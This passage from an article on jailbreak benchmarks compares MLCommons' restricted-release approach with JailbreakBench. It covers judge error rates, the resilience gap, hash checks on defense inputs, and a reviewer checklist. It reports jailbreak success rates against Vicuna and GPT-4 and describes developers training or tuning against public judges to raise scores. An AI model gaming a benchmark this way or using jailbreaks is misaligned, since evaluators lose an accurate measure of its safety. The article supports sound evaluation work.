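MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, instead limits what it releases. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* withholds the attack names, prompts, templates, code and configurations. It publishes the judge's scoring rules and measured error rates, but not the judge's component models, instructions or thresholds. Authorized auditors and trusted researchers can examine the full evidence under controlled conditions.

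One reason to limit what is released is that others could misuse it, especially against open-weight models, which nobody can patch centrally. MLCommons treats publication as irreversible and bases its release decisions on the worst realistic harm. This approach partly answers the argument that attackers could find the same information with a search engine, because that argument is weakest when attackers mainly lack specialized knowledge, as with weapons capable of mass harm.

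The other reason is that developers can train on public prompts and tune their models against a public judge, which raises scores without making the models more robust. Chao and colleagues share some of this concern. They forbid submissions from using the benchmark's judge, but the rule is hard to enforce because the judge is public. Their results also show that a fix for one attack may not stop others. A popular jailbreak template succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna but on none to GPT-4, probably because OpenAI had patched it. Another attack still succeeded on 78% of requests to GPT-4.

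MLCommons also withholds some results. It publishes each system's overall score, but combines the results of all systems when reporting on a type of harm or attack. Child-safety experts advised that separate results on child sexual exploitation would be useful to organizations that respond to it. MLCommons plans to publish them once it can attach margins of error, which it can't do with the current judge.

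Neither side measures how much published attacks help attackers or defenders, so the dispute rests on judgments about risk. What an outsider can check is easier to compare:

| Check | *JailbreakBench* | Package by Zhang and colleagues, if obtained | MLCommons, public | MLCommons, authorized access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the rate from verdicts | yes | yes | no, only totals | yes |
| Rescore the responses | yes | harmful ones on request | no | yes |
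| Resend the attacker inputs | yes, if the model is still available | yes, if the model is still available | no | yes |
| Read the text in a defense's slots | no field for it | unclear | not applicable | not applicable |

The last row doesn't apply to MLCommons because its harness sends each system a prompt and has no access to any defense inside it.

Readers can still check some results using only totals. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* sent 24 plain requests about violent crime to each of eight systems, 192 in all, so its unsafe rate of 1.56% means three responses. More seriously, the benchmark's overall results conflict with the judge's published error rate. In tests against human labels, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses. At that rate, it would flag 37.9% of the benchmark's responses even if all of them were safe, but the benchmark reports unsafe rates of only 11.08%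 for plain requests and 18.65% under attack. The labeled sample was probably much harder to judge than the full set, in which case the judge's error rate on the benchmark itself is unknown. Outsiders can't resolve the conflict without the responses.

Giving independent auditors controlled access could resolve this. The MLCommons paper reports only one review, in which a member organization reviewed the attack code. The paper also discloses that one of the tested models had helped generate prompts for one of the attacks, a conflict that MLCommons noticed only after the runs. Outsiders could not have found this conflict because they don't know which attacks the benchmark uses.

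Evaluators who withhold attacks can still let outsiders check for grants by publishing a hash of the attacker's text and a hash of the text in each slot. If a slot's hash matches the hash of the attacker's text, the defense read what the attacker sent. If the benchmark's requests are public, a reader can also hash the recorded request and see whether it matches a slot. Hashes match only if the texts are identical, including the spacing, and an evaluator could still log the wrong text, so an auditor should compare some hashes with the original prompts.

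### From MLCommons v0.5 to v1.0

The benchmark reached its present form in three steps, by the account in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*.

| Version | Date | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| v0.5 | October 2025 | Plain and attacked versions of the same requests, and the *resilience gap* between them |
| v0.7 | February 2026 | A public classification of attacks by how they work, with rules for choosing among them, but no new results |
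| v1.0 | 2026 | A complete run, with documented selection of models and requests, human labels and disclosure rules |

The resilience gap is the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share under attack. It fell from 19.8 points in v0.5 to 7.57 in v1.0, but the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed, so the drop is not evidence that models became safer. Three of the eight systems in v1.0 had negative gaps, meaning they responded safely more often under attack. These systems may have detected the attacks or failed to interpret them, or the judge may have misclassified their responses.

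Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark still draws its 264 plain requests from a public practice set. For version 1.1, MLCommons plans to use its private official set, which would make it harder to train models on the test requests but leave outsiders with less to inspect. MLCommons also plans a larger set of human labels. In version 1.0, nine people labeled the first 40 of 859 responses, and one person labeled the rest.

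### A checklist for reviewers

For an encoded attack, the first question matters most.

1. What text filled each of the defense's slots, and did the researchers confirm it from the prompts their harness sent?
2. Is there an undefended result for the same attacker inputs, including any image?
3. Which inputs does the real system accept that the evaluation left out?
4. How many refusals came from the guard, and how many from the model?
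5. How often does the defended system refuse harmless requests?
6. Which judge version and instructions did the researchers use, and what counted as success?
7. How many attempts did each attack get, and how did the plain request do with the same number?
8. Which model version, provider, dates, decoding settings and system message apply to each result?
9. Can a reader obtain the exact code that ran, including uncommitted changes?
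10. Where are the verdicts for each request, and who decides who may see the responses and attack texts?
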